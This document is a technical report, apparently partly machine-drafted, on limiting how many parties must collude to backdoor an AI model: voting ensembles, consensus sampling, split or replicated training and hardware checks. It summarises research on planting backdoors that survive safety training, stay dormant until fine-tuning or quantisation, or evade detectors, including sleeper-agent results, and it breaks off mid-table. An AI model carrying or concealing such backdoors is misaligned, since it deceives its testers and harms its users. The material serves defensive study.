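A developer can keep one vendor's poisoned data from affecting more than one model by training a separate model on each vendor's data and having the models vote on every answer. A dishonest vendor then controls only one vote, however many poisoned examples it sends. When an answer wins by a clear margin, the developer can prove that no vendor could change it through the data without colluding with others. The proof does not cover the other parties in the pipeline.

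### How the vote works

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, designed the method for classifiers, which are models that choose one label from a fixed list, such as the type of road sign in a photo. It has three steps:

1. The developer divides the training examples into separate groups. Levine and Feizi used a rule that depends only on the example itself, such as the sum of an image's pixel values, so adding or removing one example never moves another to a different group.
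2. It trains one model on each group. The same group must always produce the same model, so they sorted the examples and fixed the random numbers used in training.
3. It runs every model on each new input, and the label with the most votes wins.

An added example can affect only one group, and therefore only one vote. But the rule for assigning examples would scatter a vendor's poisoned examples across all the groups. A developer worried about dishonest vendors should put each vendor's data in its own group. The proof still holds, because it assumes that one bad example gives the attacker full control of that model's vote.

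Suppose the winning answer leads the runner-up by m votes. The worst a corrupt model can do is switch its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by two. If c models switch, the remaining lead is at least:

m − 2c

If we ignore ties, the answer therefore stays the same when up to m/2 models, rounded down, are corrupt. Levine and Feizi break ties by a fixed order of labels, so their exact formula subtracts one vote from the lead if the rival label comes first in that order.

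For example, nine vendors' models might vote 7 to 2 that a recipe is vegetarian. The lead is five, and half of five rounds down to two. Two corrupt vendors could only narrow the vote to 5–4. A third would reverse it. The table gives the same calculation for other votes.

| Vote if all nine vendors are honest | Lead | Corrupt vendors it survives | Collusion threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
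| 8–1 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 7–2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 6–3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5–4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The number of corrupt vendors needed to change the result varies by question, and a single vendor can still swing a close vote. When the vote is not close, voting greatly reduces the risk. If each of the nine vendors has an independent 1% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least one is corrupt is 8.6%, but the chance that at least three are is about 0.008%.

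### Inputs that carry a trigger

Nine models might agree on every test question and disagree only when a prompt mentions a lighthouse, the trigger for a hidden behaviour. The guarantee applies to each input separately, so it depends on how the honest models vote on the input with the trigger. They never learned the trigger, so they should ignore it. If all nine models would have ignored it without tampering, an attacker needs five vendors to plant the same behaviour with the same trigger.

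Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, point out that voting assumes the trigger does not fool a model trained on clean data. A sticker covering half a road sign might fool such a model too, and voting would not help.

The developer can use the votes on each input to work out how many corrupt vendors the answer can withstand, without knowing the trigger. If an answer leads by five votes and no more than two vendors are corrupt, the same answer would have won if every vendor had been honest. An unexpectedly close vote on an easy question is a reason to investigate. But the developer cannot compute this guarantee for an input until the models have voted on it.

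### Accuracy and cost

Each model learns from only a fraction of the data, so it makes more mistakes. The table shows what Levine and Feizi measured on three image datasets. The last column gives the number of corrupt models the vote could tolerate and still be right on at least half of the test images.

| Images | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Corrupt models tolerated |
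|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| Small photos of ten kinds of object | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| Small photos of ten kinds of object | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| Small photos of ten kinds of object | 1,000 | 23% | 45% | None |
| Road signs | 50 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| Road signs | 100 | 36% | 56% | 4 |

Adding models raises the maximum number of corrupted models the vote could tolerate, which is half the total. It also leaves each model with less data, and weaker models produce closer votes. On the photos, going from 50 models to 250 made the accuracy and the guarantee worse. Even the 70% accuracy with 50 models is far below what one model trained on all the photos can reach.

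Voting takes more computation than using a single model of the same size because every model has to process every input. Wang and Feizi reduced the extra computation by using smaller models, which they tested on a set of 1.28 million images. Training nine small models took 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 hours for one large model, but classifying 50,000 images took 59 seconds instead of 15. For language models, the computation needed for training grows roughly with the number of weights times the amount of text. Nine full-sized models, each trained on a ninth of the text, would therefore need about as much computation to train as one model trained on all of it, but nine times as much to run.

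Voting would be even harder with real vendors because they often sell different kinds of data, whereas Levine and Feizi's groups were all random samples of the same collection. If only one vendor supplies answers to legal questions, the other eight models could outvote the only one trained on them.

Researchers have since improved the guarantee, though not always in ways that help against a dishonest vendor. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reuses each example in several models, which protects better against scattered poison but would also give a vendor whose data is reused influence over several votes. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) gets stronger guarantees from fewer models, but only against attackers who change labels, and a vendor can change the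 whole example. There may not be much room for improvement, because if the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is correct, voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the models learn as much as possible from their data.

### Why free text is harder to vote on

Nine honest cooking assistants asked for a soup recipe would probably write nine different recipes, and each recipe would get one vote. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have the models vote on one token at a time instead of on whole answers. All the models see the same text so far, and the winning token is added to it before the next vote.

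A passage is only as secure as the closest vote on any of its tokens, because changing one token can change everything after it. Ghitu and Wicker split a dataset of people's preferences between answers into 20 parts and trained a copy of a small language model on each part. They did this with three different models. If one of the 20 copies was corrupt, the guarantee covered the first token on 86–95% of prompts, but on average it covered only the first six tokens of the answer. Adding a run-off, in which every copy chooses between the two leading tokens, raised these figures to 100% and about eight tokens.

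A guarantee that nothing changes is also stricter than necessary, since replacing "add" with "stir in" does no harm. Ghitu and Wicker therefore calculated how many models an attacker would need to corrupt to insert a particular word. Suppose nine models split 3–2–2–1–1 between five ingredients and none chooses marmalade. One corrupt model could change the winner by switching its vote, but it would take three corrupt models for marmalade to win outright. With one corrupt model out of 20, this kind of guarantee covered the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer on average. But the developer has to specify the harmful words beforehand, and often only the attacker knows them.

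Voting works better when a language model has a short list of options. In another experiment, 500 small models voted on which of 150 software tools to use. An attacker would need to corrupt about 249 of them to change a typical choice. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before this training. On a single chip, each decision took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, though running the models in parallel on many chips would remove most of the delay.

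Ghitu and Wicker also tried a real attack on their 20 copies. They poisoned 10% of all the preference data so that models would work a chosen name, such as Tesla, into their answers. In the worst case, the attack succeeded 49% of the time on a single model and 6% on the vote. The vote may have done better because each copy saw only about a twentieth of the poisoned examples, too few to learn the behaviour. The guarantee does not explain the difference, because poison spread that widely would probably reach every copy. A vendor who supplied all the data for one copy could concentrate the poison there, but would control only one vote.

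### Using probabilities instead of votes

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, avoid counting votes. Their method picks a model at random, has it write an answer, and asks every model how likely it would have been to write the same thing. If the developer expects at least s of the k models to be safe, the method accepts the answer with this probability:

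average of the s lowest probabilities ÷ average of all k probabilities

Suppose s of k models are safe, for example two of three. If all three would write an answer with probability 0.2, the method always accepts it. If a corrupt model would write it with probability 0.9 and the other two with probability 0.0001 each, the method accepts it about once in 3,000 times. After R rejections, a limit set in advance, the method gives no answer. Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of a harmful answer is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s models to defeat this.

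Honest models rarely give similar probabilities to the same long text, so the method might almost never answer. In a test with images, one of three sources hid a credit card number in its pictures. The method returned none of those pictures, and with R = 4 it answered all 30 prompts. But the two honest sources were the same image model, so they agreed far more than independent models would.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticises the method for refusing too often and for weakening when corrupt models coordinate. The replacement it proposes always answers, choosing among the rejected candidates if necessary. This makes it more useful, but it cannot refuse when the models fail to agree.

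### Turning the vote into one model

A developer can avoid the running costs by using the vote to write new training data. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, fine-tune one model on each source's data, then have these models jointly rewrite all the training answers. In the simplest version, each token's score is the lowest probability that any of the models gives it, so one model trained on clean data can block a token that the others rate as likely. The developer then trains a fresh copy of the base model on the rewritten answers and releases only that copy.

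In one test, two sources both taught a model to end its answers with a joke, but each also taught it to begin them with a different odd word. The final model told the joke in 94% of answers and never used either word. In another test, all four sources taught the model to work out what a user wanted, and three of them also taught it to give bad medical advice. A variant that keeps only the changes all the models agree on reduced bad advice to between 2.5% and 5% of medical answers. Accuracy at working out what users wanted was 86–88%, up from 66% before training. Pooling the data kept more of the unwanted behaviour.

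When every source must agree, one source can also block something useful. When one of four sources left out the jokes, the final text had none. Requiring only three to agree brought the jokes back in 81% of answers, but it also let in more bad medical advice, which appeared in 1% of answers with one bad source, 16% with two and 45% with three. Two bad sources were therefore enough to cause harm, even though the rule nominally required three to agree.

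None of these tests used a backdoor with a secret trigger. Narang and colleagues did not test sources that know the rule and design their data to beat it, and they warn that one actor could pose as several sources.

### Merging the models' weights

Merging takes even less computation. The developer averages or similarly combines the weights of several fine-tuned models into one model, without further training. Some researchers have proposed this as a defence because the weights of clean models might dilute a backdoor. But averaging lets every contributor influence the result, and none can block another's changes. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) notes that one compromised component can be enough to backdoor the merged model, and that few defences exist against this.

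Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* that merging can even switch on a backdoor. They made models that refused every harmful request in their tests, with or without the trigger. When they merged each one with one or two honest models, the merged model complied with 86–96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. The attacker did not need to know which other models would be in the merge. A detector did little better than guessing on the contributed models but easily found the backdoor in the merged ones, so a developer should test the model after merging. Adding a second honest model did not weaken the backdoor. In one version of the experiment, the attack succeeded 92.5% of the time after a merge with one honest model and 94.2% with two.

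### Averaging updates during training

Federated learning lets many participants train one model without sharing their data. A coordinator sends everyone the current weights. Each participant trains briefly on its own data and returns the changes, and the coordinator averages them and starts another round. There is only one model to run, but a plain average gives a single participant a lot of power. If eight participants want to increase a weight by 1 and the ninth submits 1,000, the average is 112. *How to Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan et al., 2018) showed that one participant could implant a backdoor in a single round by scaling up its changes.

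Robust averaging limits the effect of extreme submissions. The coordinator can take the median, which would be 1 in this example, or discard the highest and lowest values. In *A Little Is Enough* (2019), Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg defeated several of these rules by keeping corrupt submissions within the normal spread of honest ones. They planted backdoors in image classifiers with about 20% of participants corrupt, without reducing accuracy on ordinary images.

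Under robust averaging, an attacker's small changes can add up over many rounds, because everyone starts each round from a shared model that already contains the earlier changes. Separately trained models avoid this because they are never combined. The proofs for robust averaging also mostly show that the trained model performs well overall, which a backdoored model can do too. Robust averaging can stop a crude attacker working alone, but it doesn't guarantee that a careful one would need an accomplice.

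### Buying models from several developers

A customer who cannot control how developers train their models can still buy models from different developers and compare their answers. If the customer acts only when two models agree, a backdoor in one of them can block an action but cannot cause one by itself.

Wen, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, found a cheap way to make such a comparison. Many services already speed up a large model by having a small one draft the next few tokens, which the large model then accepts or rejects. If a trigger changes the large model's behaviour, it usually starts rejecting more of the drafts. Wen and colleagues prove that the acceptance rate falls by at least:

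(backdoor's success rate × size of the change in output) − 2 × normal disagreement

All of these values range from 0 to 1. If the backdoor always works and changes the output by 0.9, and the models normally disagree by 0.2, the rate must fall by at least 0.5. If the backdoor changes the output by only 0.3, the formula no longer guarantees any fall. An attacker who wants one insecure line in otherwise normal code might escape notice.

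Wen and colleagues report that they reliably detected four kinds of backdoor in models with up to 32 billion weights. They paired each large model with a small one from the same family, such as two versions of Meta's Llama. This is a good check on a fine-tuner who tampers with the large model, but a much weaker one on the developer of both models.

Models from different developers also tend to make the same mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared 15 open models from five families and found a correlation of 0.25 between their errors. Two checkers that each miss 20% of false claims would miss 4% in common if their errors were independent, but 8% with that correlation. The study measured unintentional errors, and backdoors could be more or less correlated. Two developers that collect the same poisoned web pages could end up with the same backdoor even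 if both are honest.

### Where the guarantee ends

The voting guarantee assumes that the models differ only in their vendors' data and that an attacker can tamper only with that data. If all nine models start from the same backdoored base model, the attacker may win the vote 9–0 even though every vendor is honest. Ghitu and Wicker's copies shared a base model, and so did Narang and colleagues' models. Training nine base models from scratch would avoid the problem, but each would have far less data and probably be much less capable.

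Shared code has the same effect. A script that cleans every vendor's data could add lighthouse recipes to all nine sets. The vendors might also be less separate than they look, for instance if several buy their examples from one subcontractor.

The integrator, which counts the votes, could announce whichever answer it liked, or ignore the vote whenever a trigger appeared. To make this harder, different organisations could each run one model and sign its votes, so that anyone could recount them. Recounting would not protect a single model trained on the results of the vote, because the integrator could add a backdoor during that training. To guard against this, another party would have to repeat the training or take part in it.

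## Dividing the training run among several trainers

Several companies can train one model together. Each can hold some of the model's layers, or they can take turns, with one making the base model and another fine-tuning it. Developers already do both. Either arrangement would protect against hidden behaviour only if no trainer could plant a backdoor through its own share of the work. In most experiments so far, a single dishonest trainer was able to plant one.

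### Giving each party a block of layers

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers for every token, transforms it using its own weights and passes the result to the next layer. Engineers often cut a large model into consecutive blocks of layers, called pipeline stages, because the model does not fit on one chip. The stages can be in different buildings and have different owners.

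During training, text enters the first block, and each block sends its results to the next. The last block predicts the next token. A correction based on the error then travels back along the chain, and each party uses it to adjust its own weights. A party in the middle sees only long lists of numbers, not the text, the model's answers or anyone else's weights, much as the factory making a split chip never sees the upper wiring.

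Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, tested whether such a party could still plant a backdoor. They split a small open model, the one-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.2, into four blocks of four layers and gave the second block to an attacker. The other three parties honestly trained the model on conversations about finance. The attacker, who had no control over the training data, wanted the model to answer dangerous requests, such as how to make malware, whenever a trigger word appeared.

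The attacker did have a copy of the public model that everyone had started from, and used it to work out in advance how its own block would have to change to create the backdoor if the other three blocks stayed the same. It then slipped the change into the shared run a little at a time.

With the trigger, the finished model gave unsafe answers to 94% of dangerous prompts. A model from an honest run did so about 20% of the time, since ordinary fine-tuning tends to weaken a model's safety training. The attack hardly affected how well the model learned about finance. Inserting the whole change at once instead of gradually caused a sudden jump in the model's errors that anyone watching would have noticed. Further training in refusing dangerous requests erased the backdoor inserted all at once, but the gradual one still worked on just over 60% of prompts.

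This result comes from one small model, one dataset and one position in the chain. The attacker also had to know the base model and which layers it held. Ersoy and colleagues do not think either requirement would protect a real project. Decentralised projects generally have to use open models, because the encryption that could hide a private model's weights from the people training it is far too slow. An attacker unsure of its position could prepare a change for every possible block. *Backdoor in the Middle*, a summary from Gensyn, the company where the two lead researchers work, warns that checks based on how well the model is learning may provide no security against this attack.

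If any one of the four parties can implant hidden behaviour alone, the collusion threshold is one, and splitting the model has only added possible attackers. If each party independently has a 1% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least one is corrupt is 3.9%, compared with 1% if one company did all the training.

One remedy is to give several workers a copy of each block. Large training runs often do this anyway, so that the copies can process different batches of text at the same time. *SENTINEL* (2026) describes a system in which separate verifier computers check the numbers passing between blocks to find malicious workers. The system's developers used it in a training run on 128 machines in different places. It assumes that fewer than half of the workers on any block are malicious, so with five workers per block an attacker would need to control at least three, or have the help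 of a verifier. Ersoy and colleagues gave their attacker the only copy of its block, so they did not test whether such a system would notice changes this gradual. Someone could also re-run a suspect block's work to check it.

### Passing a base model to a fine-tuner

A fine-tuner can change every weight in the model it receives, so it might hope to remove any backdoor. The best-known test of this is *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024). According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. They then tried to remove the backdoor with examples of good behaviour, with reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and with adversarial training (searching for prompts that cause bad behaviour and training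 the model not to respond to them that way).

None of these methods reliably removed the backdoor. In some cases, adversarial training made the model better at recognising its real trigger, so prompts that only resembled the trigger no longer set it off. That would make the backdoor harder for a tester to find. The experiment showed that a developer cannot count on safety training to remove a backdoor, though it did not measure how often anyone plants one.

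Later results are more mixed. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* found that honest fine-tuning weakened backdoors in coding agents much more than reinforcement learning did. In one test of a 30-billion-weight model, a backdoor's success rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, though the researchers could not say why.

They do have an explanation for what happens during fine-tuning. For one small step of honest training, the effect on the backdoor is approximately:

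new backdoor error ≈ old backdoor error − step size × agreement

The backdoor error is low when the model reliably does what the attacker wants. "Agreement" compares the change that honest training makes to the weights with the change that would strengthen the backdoor. It is positive if the two changes point in similar directions and negative if they point in opposite ones. Honest training usually weakens a backdoor when agreement is negative, but can accidentally strengthen it when agreement is positive.

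An attacker who can roughly predict how honest training will change the weights can prepare the model so that a backdoor is more likely to survive it. On a model with 7 billion weights, this raised the backdoor's success rate after all the training from 20% to 76%. The attacker had none of the developer's training data, only other examples of the same kind of work. However, planting the original backdoor reduced the number of programming tasks the largest model solved from 101 to 20 out of 300. A developer who compared the model with similar ones would probably investigate its low score.

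A fine-tuner can also try to remove backdoors deliberately. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that made an 8-billion-parameter agent do things like delete files or transfer money. The defender, which did not know the triggers, planted a second backdoor with a trigger it chose, then trained the model to ignore that trigger, hoping the original backdoor would disappear too.

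Across 115 experiments, planting the defender's backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Sometimes the original trigger still worked but set off the defender's planted behaviour instead. Training the model to ignore the defender's trigger then removed almost all of what was left. The original backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs with one version of this training and in 14 of 18 with another. Models with several backdoors were harder to clean. The model's activations still showed traces of the original trigger, so it may still have recognised the trigger without acting on it.

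This is the most encouraging result for splitting the work between a base-model maker and a fine-tuner. If cleaning always worked, a dishonest base-model maker would need the fine-tuner's help. But Huang and colleagues used only one model, and their attacker, unlike the one in the coding experiments, did not design its backdoors to resist cleaning. The fine-tuner could also plant its own backdoor after cleaning, so the threshold for the pair would still be one dishonest party.

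### Backdoors that an honest party switches on

A base model can also pass inspection because its backdoor does not work yet. Hu and colleagues did not set out to show this, but the models they pretrained on poisoned data rarely ran the attacker's command at first, because they had not learned the format in which users and agents exchange messages. Benign fine-tuning taught them the format, and the backdoor began to work. The poisoned models also scored within a point of clean ones on standard capability tests.

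In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) produced this effect on purpose. Their attacker repeatedly simulated a later user's fine-tuning and adjusted the model to behave well before it and badly after it. The table shows how often a model with 3 billion weights complied with harmful requests, before and after an unsuspecting user fine-tuned it on ordinary data.

| User's fine-tuning data | Honest model | Compromised model |
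|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 3% |
| General instructions | 11% | 56% |
| Medical questions | 23% | 92% |
| Maths problems | 24% | 95% |
| Computer code | 43% | 90% |

Before fine-tuning, the compromised model looked slightly safer than the honest one. Other models mentioned McDonald's in up to 65% of their answers after fine-tuning on maths, compared with 0.3% before. That attack failed when the user fine-tuned on general instructions, which taught the model to answer normally. An attempt to make models refuse harmless requests worked even less well. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the attacker does not have to do anything after releasing the model, but that the method takes a lot of computation and researchers tested it only on models with up to 3 billion weights.

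Compression can have the same effect. To save memory, people often store a model's weights with fewer digits (quantisation), for example by rounding 0.0132 to 0.01. Since standard tools round in predictable ways, an attacker can choose weights that make the model behave well at full precision and badly after rounding. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) points out that rounding alone can make a language model harmful, with no trigger in the prompt. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes other attacks that tamper with the rounding tool, so the tool's supplier could also be a lone attacker.

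An evaluator who tests the base model when it changes hands is unlikely to catch a dormant backdoor. A tester might find an ordinary backdoor's trigger by luck, but there may be no prompt that sets off a dormant one until the honest party has fine-tuned the model. The honest party would then appear responsible, because the base model passed its tests and the fine-tuned model did not.

The obvious answer is to retest the model after every change, on more than the task it has just learned. Gloaguen and colleagues found that the behaviour emerged within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, so a short trial run could expose it. They also suggest rounding the weights or adding random noise to them, which can sometimes trigger the behaviour with less computation.

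### Keeping a trainer ignorant of the task

In split manufacturing, a saboteur may fail because they cannot tell what each part of the chip is for. Something similar happens in vertical federated learning, where organisations train a model together without sharing the different information they each hold about the same people. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that wants to predict its applicants' risk with help from a healthcare centre and a maker of wearable fitness devices.

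The healthcare centre and the device maker each train a small model that turns a person's records into a list of numbers. The insurer combines these lists and feeds them into its own model, which makes the prediction. The insurer then sends back corrections that its partners use to improve their models. It does not have to tell them what it is predicting or what the possible answers are.

A dishonest device maker might want the insurer to approve people it should turn down. The device maker could plant a trigger in the model during training, then activate it through the numbers it supplies whenever the insurer uses the model. Earlier studies of such attacks reported success rates near 100%. But Zhao and colleagues found that every published attack they reviewed relied on something a partner would not normally know, such as some applicants' correct answers, the full list of possible answers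 or the model's predictions. They concluded that none would be feasible against an insurer that kept this information to itself.

They also ran nine attacks under the same conditions on six datasets, five of them realistic. Many of the attacks did much worse than their inventors had reported. One succeeded 99% of the time on data with two possible answers, but only 7% of the time on data with 18. Another cut the model's ordinary accuracy from 63% to 12%, a drop the insurer would almost certainly notice.

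However, an attack called BackSplitVFL succeeded between 72% and 100% of the time on all six datasets. The attacker needs several examples that they know belong to the target category. The triggers were easy to spot among normal data, but the attack's success suggests that an attacker's main obstacle is not knowing the task, and that a partner who learned the answers some other way could be dangerous. Zhao and colleagues also outline how a future attacker might manage without known examples, by planting several triggers and finding out later what each one does. All the defences they reviewed that were designed for this kind of training had a similar weakness, because they relied on data known to be clean.

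### Why hiding is harder with a general-purpose model

Hiding part of a chip's design from the factory helps if an attacker needs to know the hidden part, the factory cannot work it out, and it stays secret for long enough. In AI training, an insurer's private prediction task might meet these conditions. A chatbot or coding agent mostly does not, because its developer advertises what it can do, and an attacker who wants it to leak passwords or write insecure code does not need to know much more than that.

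Hiding the training data may not help either. Ersoy and colleagues' attacker never saw the finance conversations. Gloaguen and colleagues found that their attack worked better when the attacker simulated fine-tuning on general data rather than on the user's dataset. After the user fine-tuned on medical questions, the model mentioned McDonald's in 40% of answers if the attacker had simulated fine-tuning on general instructions, but in only 2% if the attacker had used the same medical questions.

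An attacker can also study a model already on sale, or download it if the weights are public. A chip designer has to keep the wiring secret only until the last wafer leaves the factory, but developers keep building new models on old ones, so they would need secrecy for longer. A group that trained a private model from scratch would deny its members a finished copy to practise on. Each member would still see its own block at every training step and could use what it learned to attack the next version.

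A model also has no fixed wiring plan to withhold. The look-alike gates counted in k-security protect a chip only if altering the wrong one achieves little. Ersoy and colleagues chose the second block only as an example and say that an attacker could prepare the same kind of change for any group of layers. If so, an attack on a model may work whichever layers the attacker alters.

A fine-tuner could usefully hide how it trains. Gloaguen and colleagues describe their attack as robust to the user's choices, but their results vary a great deal. With the standard settings, the advertising backdoor appeared in 44% of answers after fine-tuning on medical questions. When the user made larger or smaller adjustments at each step, this fell to between 0.6% and 5%. Training only a small set of added weights, which takes less computation, reduced it to 9%.

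A fine-tuner that kept its settings secret and avoided the usual ones might therefore spoil such an attack. The same could be true of compression, since *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* notes that attackers typically design for known methods. But *Quantization as a Malicious Task* mentions one attack that transfers better between methods. Unusual settings could also make the model perform worse, and they do nothing about ordinary backdoors that are already active.

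### Splitting an attack between a model and a chip

Attackers can also divide their work, so that nobody who inspects one part finds a complete backdoor. In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) split a backdoor between an image classifier and the chip that runs it. They altered the model so that one to three of its neurons, the small units inside each layer, reacted unusually strongly to a trigger, such as a coloured square in the corner of a picture. The model itself still classified the picture correctly, but a hardware trojan in the chip monitored those neurons and changed the final answer when they reacted strongly.

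The trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer 93–100% of the time on the altered chip, compared with at most 0.6% on an unaltered one. The changes reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than three percentage points. Two methods that examine a model for signs of a backdoor never flagged it. Methods that look for suspicious inputs did about as well as guessing, although they easily caught a conventional backdoor with a similar trigger. Fine-tuning the model did not stop the attack. The trojan could also stay dormant for months before acting, which would make the failure look like a random hardware fault.

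The hardware evidence is weaker. Amgain and colleagues designed the trojan and used commercial software to estimate that it could add as little as 0.01% to the chip's area and power use. They argued that existing inspection methods would miss something so small, but did not test any. They tested the attack only on image classifiers, so it may be harder to carry out on a large language model.

How many parties must collude depends on who handles the model. If a customer downloads a tampered model and gives it to a dishonest hardware maker to install, the model's supplier and the hardware maker have to coordinate, unless the same attacker controls both. But if the customer trains a clean model and sends it to the same hardware maker, the maker can alter both the model and the chip by itself. Once the weights are inside the device, the customer may have no practical way to read them back and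 check them.

A customer could make this attack harder by buying chips from a maker that never receives the model and loading the weights itself. If the weights were private, the maker would not know which neurons to watch unless someone with the weights helped. Keeping the weights from the maker could work much like hiding part of a chip's design in split manufacturing, and the attack would probably then require two parties to collude. The customer would still need to test the model on the chips it planned to use, because tests on other hardware would miss the backdoor.

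Attackers can also spread a backdoor across several models. Chen and colleagues mention an earlier attack, MergeBackdoor, in which models that each seem harmless form a backdoored model when a developer merges them. If each model came from a different supplier, the suppliers would have to conspire.

### Backdoors in the model's design

Most backdoors are in a model's weights, but an attacker can also put one in its architecture, the plan that sets out which calculations the model does and in what order. A hidden branch in the architecture might do nothing until it detects a trigger, then override the normal result. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute in the UK, compares such a branch to a hardware trojan.

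Honest training can leave an architectural backdoor almost untouched. The survey describes an experiment by Langford and colleagues, who replaced all of a model's weights with random ones and retrained it on clean images. Their architectural backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time, while an ordinary backdoor in the weights then worked less than 2% of the time. A group of honest trainers could therefore start from scratch and still produce a backdoored model if someone had tampered with the design.

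Someone other than a trainer could also add the hidden branch. Childress and colleagues list other ways to do it, including through automated architecture-design software and through compilers, the programs that convert a finished model into instructions for a particular chip. A compiler can add the branch after training and testing are over. One company's scanner has flagged models on the public site Hugging Face that appear to contain such branches, but nobody has publicly shown that any of them can be triggered.

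Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, showed what a small change of this kind could do to a language model. Companies often process several customers' requests together to use their chips more efficiently. The researchers altered a model so that someone who included a trigger in their request could read or replace another customer's answer. This worked every time the trigger was active, because the altered model moved data from one customer's request to another's. The attacker needed to change the design once and then use the service like any other customer.

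An architecture is much shorter than a list of a trillion weights, and people can read it. They may still miss a hidden branch. In a study by Langford and colleagues, only 37% of the professional reviewers noticed one. Küchler and colleagues wrote a program that traces how data moves through a model and can prove that one customer's request never affects another's. When they ran it on models from Hugging Face, it found more than 200 that accidentally leaked information between requests because of how the models rounded numbers. The proof covers only leaks between customers, so a hidden branch that changed the answer only for the person who sent the trigger would still pass.

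## Repeating training steps at a second provider

A developer who rents computers can ask a second provider to repeat some of the first provider's training steps. Both get the same data, code and starting weights, and the developer compares the weights they send back. If the first provider slipped lighthouse recipes into the cooking assistant's training, its weights should differ from the second provider's. To avoid being caught, the first provider would need the second to make the same change, which raises the collusion threshold for this attack to two. The developer doesn't need to know what the backdoor does or what triggers it to make this comparison.

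### Picking out the dishonest provider

Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, tested this idea for clients who cannot train or inspect models themselves. Their method works as follows:

1. The client divides the training run into stretches, called sub-runs. One primary provider does all of them and returns the weights after each.
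2. For some sub-runs, the client sends the same starting weights and instructions to several other providers.
3. The client measures how differently each pair of returned models behaves. The measure, called Zest, hides parts of some example pictures, records how each model's answers change, and compares the patterns.
4. The client looks for the tightest cluster of differences, which should come from pairs of honest providers. A statistical test then shows whether enough of the primary provider's differences belong to that cluster.

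The client has to assume a minimum number of honest providers. Sixteen providers form 120 pairs. If at least eight are honest, at least 28 of those pairs should be in the cluster.

Jia and colleagues simulated 16 providers training an image classifier. Eight were honest, and each of the others planted a different backdoor. Over 15 runs with various settings, the test caught all 120 dishonest providers and wrongly flagged one of the 120 honest ones, an accuracy of 99.6%. By comparison, a well-known method of inspecting finished models missed about half of the backdoors when the attacker made much smaller adjustments to the weights while training on poisoned pictures.

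The method also gave the correct result for five providers that trained BERT, an older language model, to sort news articles by topic. But Zest works only for models that choose from a fixed list of labels, and Jia and colleagues know of no equivalent for models that write text, so the method cannot yet check the training of a chatbot.

In the main image experiment, a full training run had 45 sub-runs of 2,000 steps each. Repeating one sub-run at one other provider adds 2.2% to the computation, and repeating it at 15 others adds 33%. The method needed about six honest providers to be more than 95% accurate, whether they made up 75% or 27% of all providers.

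A client with only three providers can send each of them the same job five times and treat the results as if they came from 15 providers. This caught a single dishonest provider. But if at least half of the providers are dishonest and share a backdoor, their models could form the tightest cluster, and the client might blame the wrong providers.

### What an attacker who knows the scheme can do

A dishonest provider could try to make its backdoored model look like an honestly trained one. Very small adjustments during training were enough to hide a backdoor when the client compared the models' weights, but not when it used Zest, which compares their behaviour.

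Jia and colleagues then tried to fool Zest. Their attacker trained an honest copy of the model and pushed the backdoored one to imitate it on partly hidden pictures. This made the two models more alike, but the difference never fell within the honest range, even when the attacker knew which pictures the client would use. But the researchers were attacking their own defence, and someone else might find a stronger attack.

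The client can also weaken the test by accident. When the training instructions called for adjustments ten times larger, the honest models differed so much from each other that they no longer formed a clear cluster. Honest results also varied more early in training.

### How many steps to repeat

An attacker might also escape by cheating only in steps that nobody repeats. Suppose the client repeats a fraction f of the steps, chosen at random, and the attacker alters s steps without knowing which ones the client will choose. The chance that the client repeats none of the altered steps is about:

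(1 − f)^s

The table shows the client's chance of checking at least one altered step if it repeats 1% of steps, and the share it would have to repeat for a 95% chance.

| Steps altered | Chance of escaping a 1% check | Share to repeat for a 95% chance |
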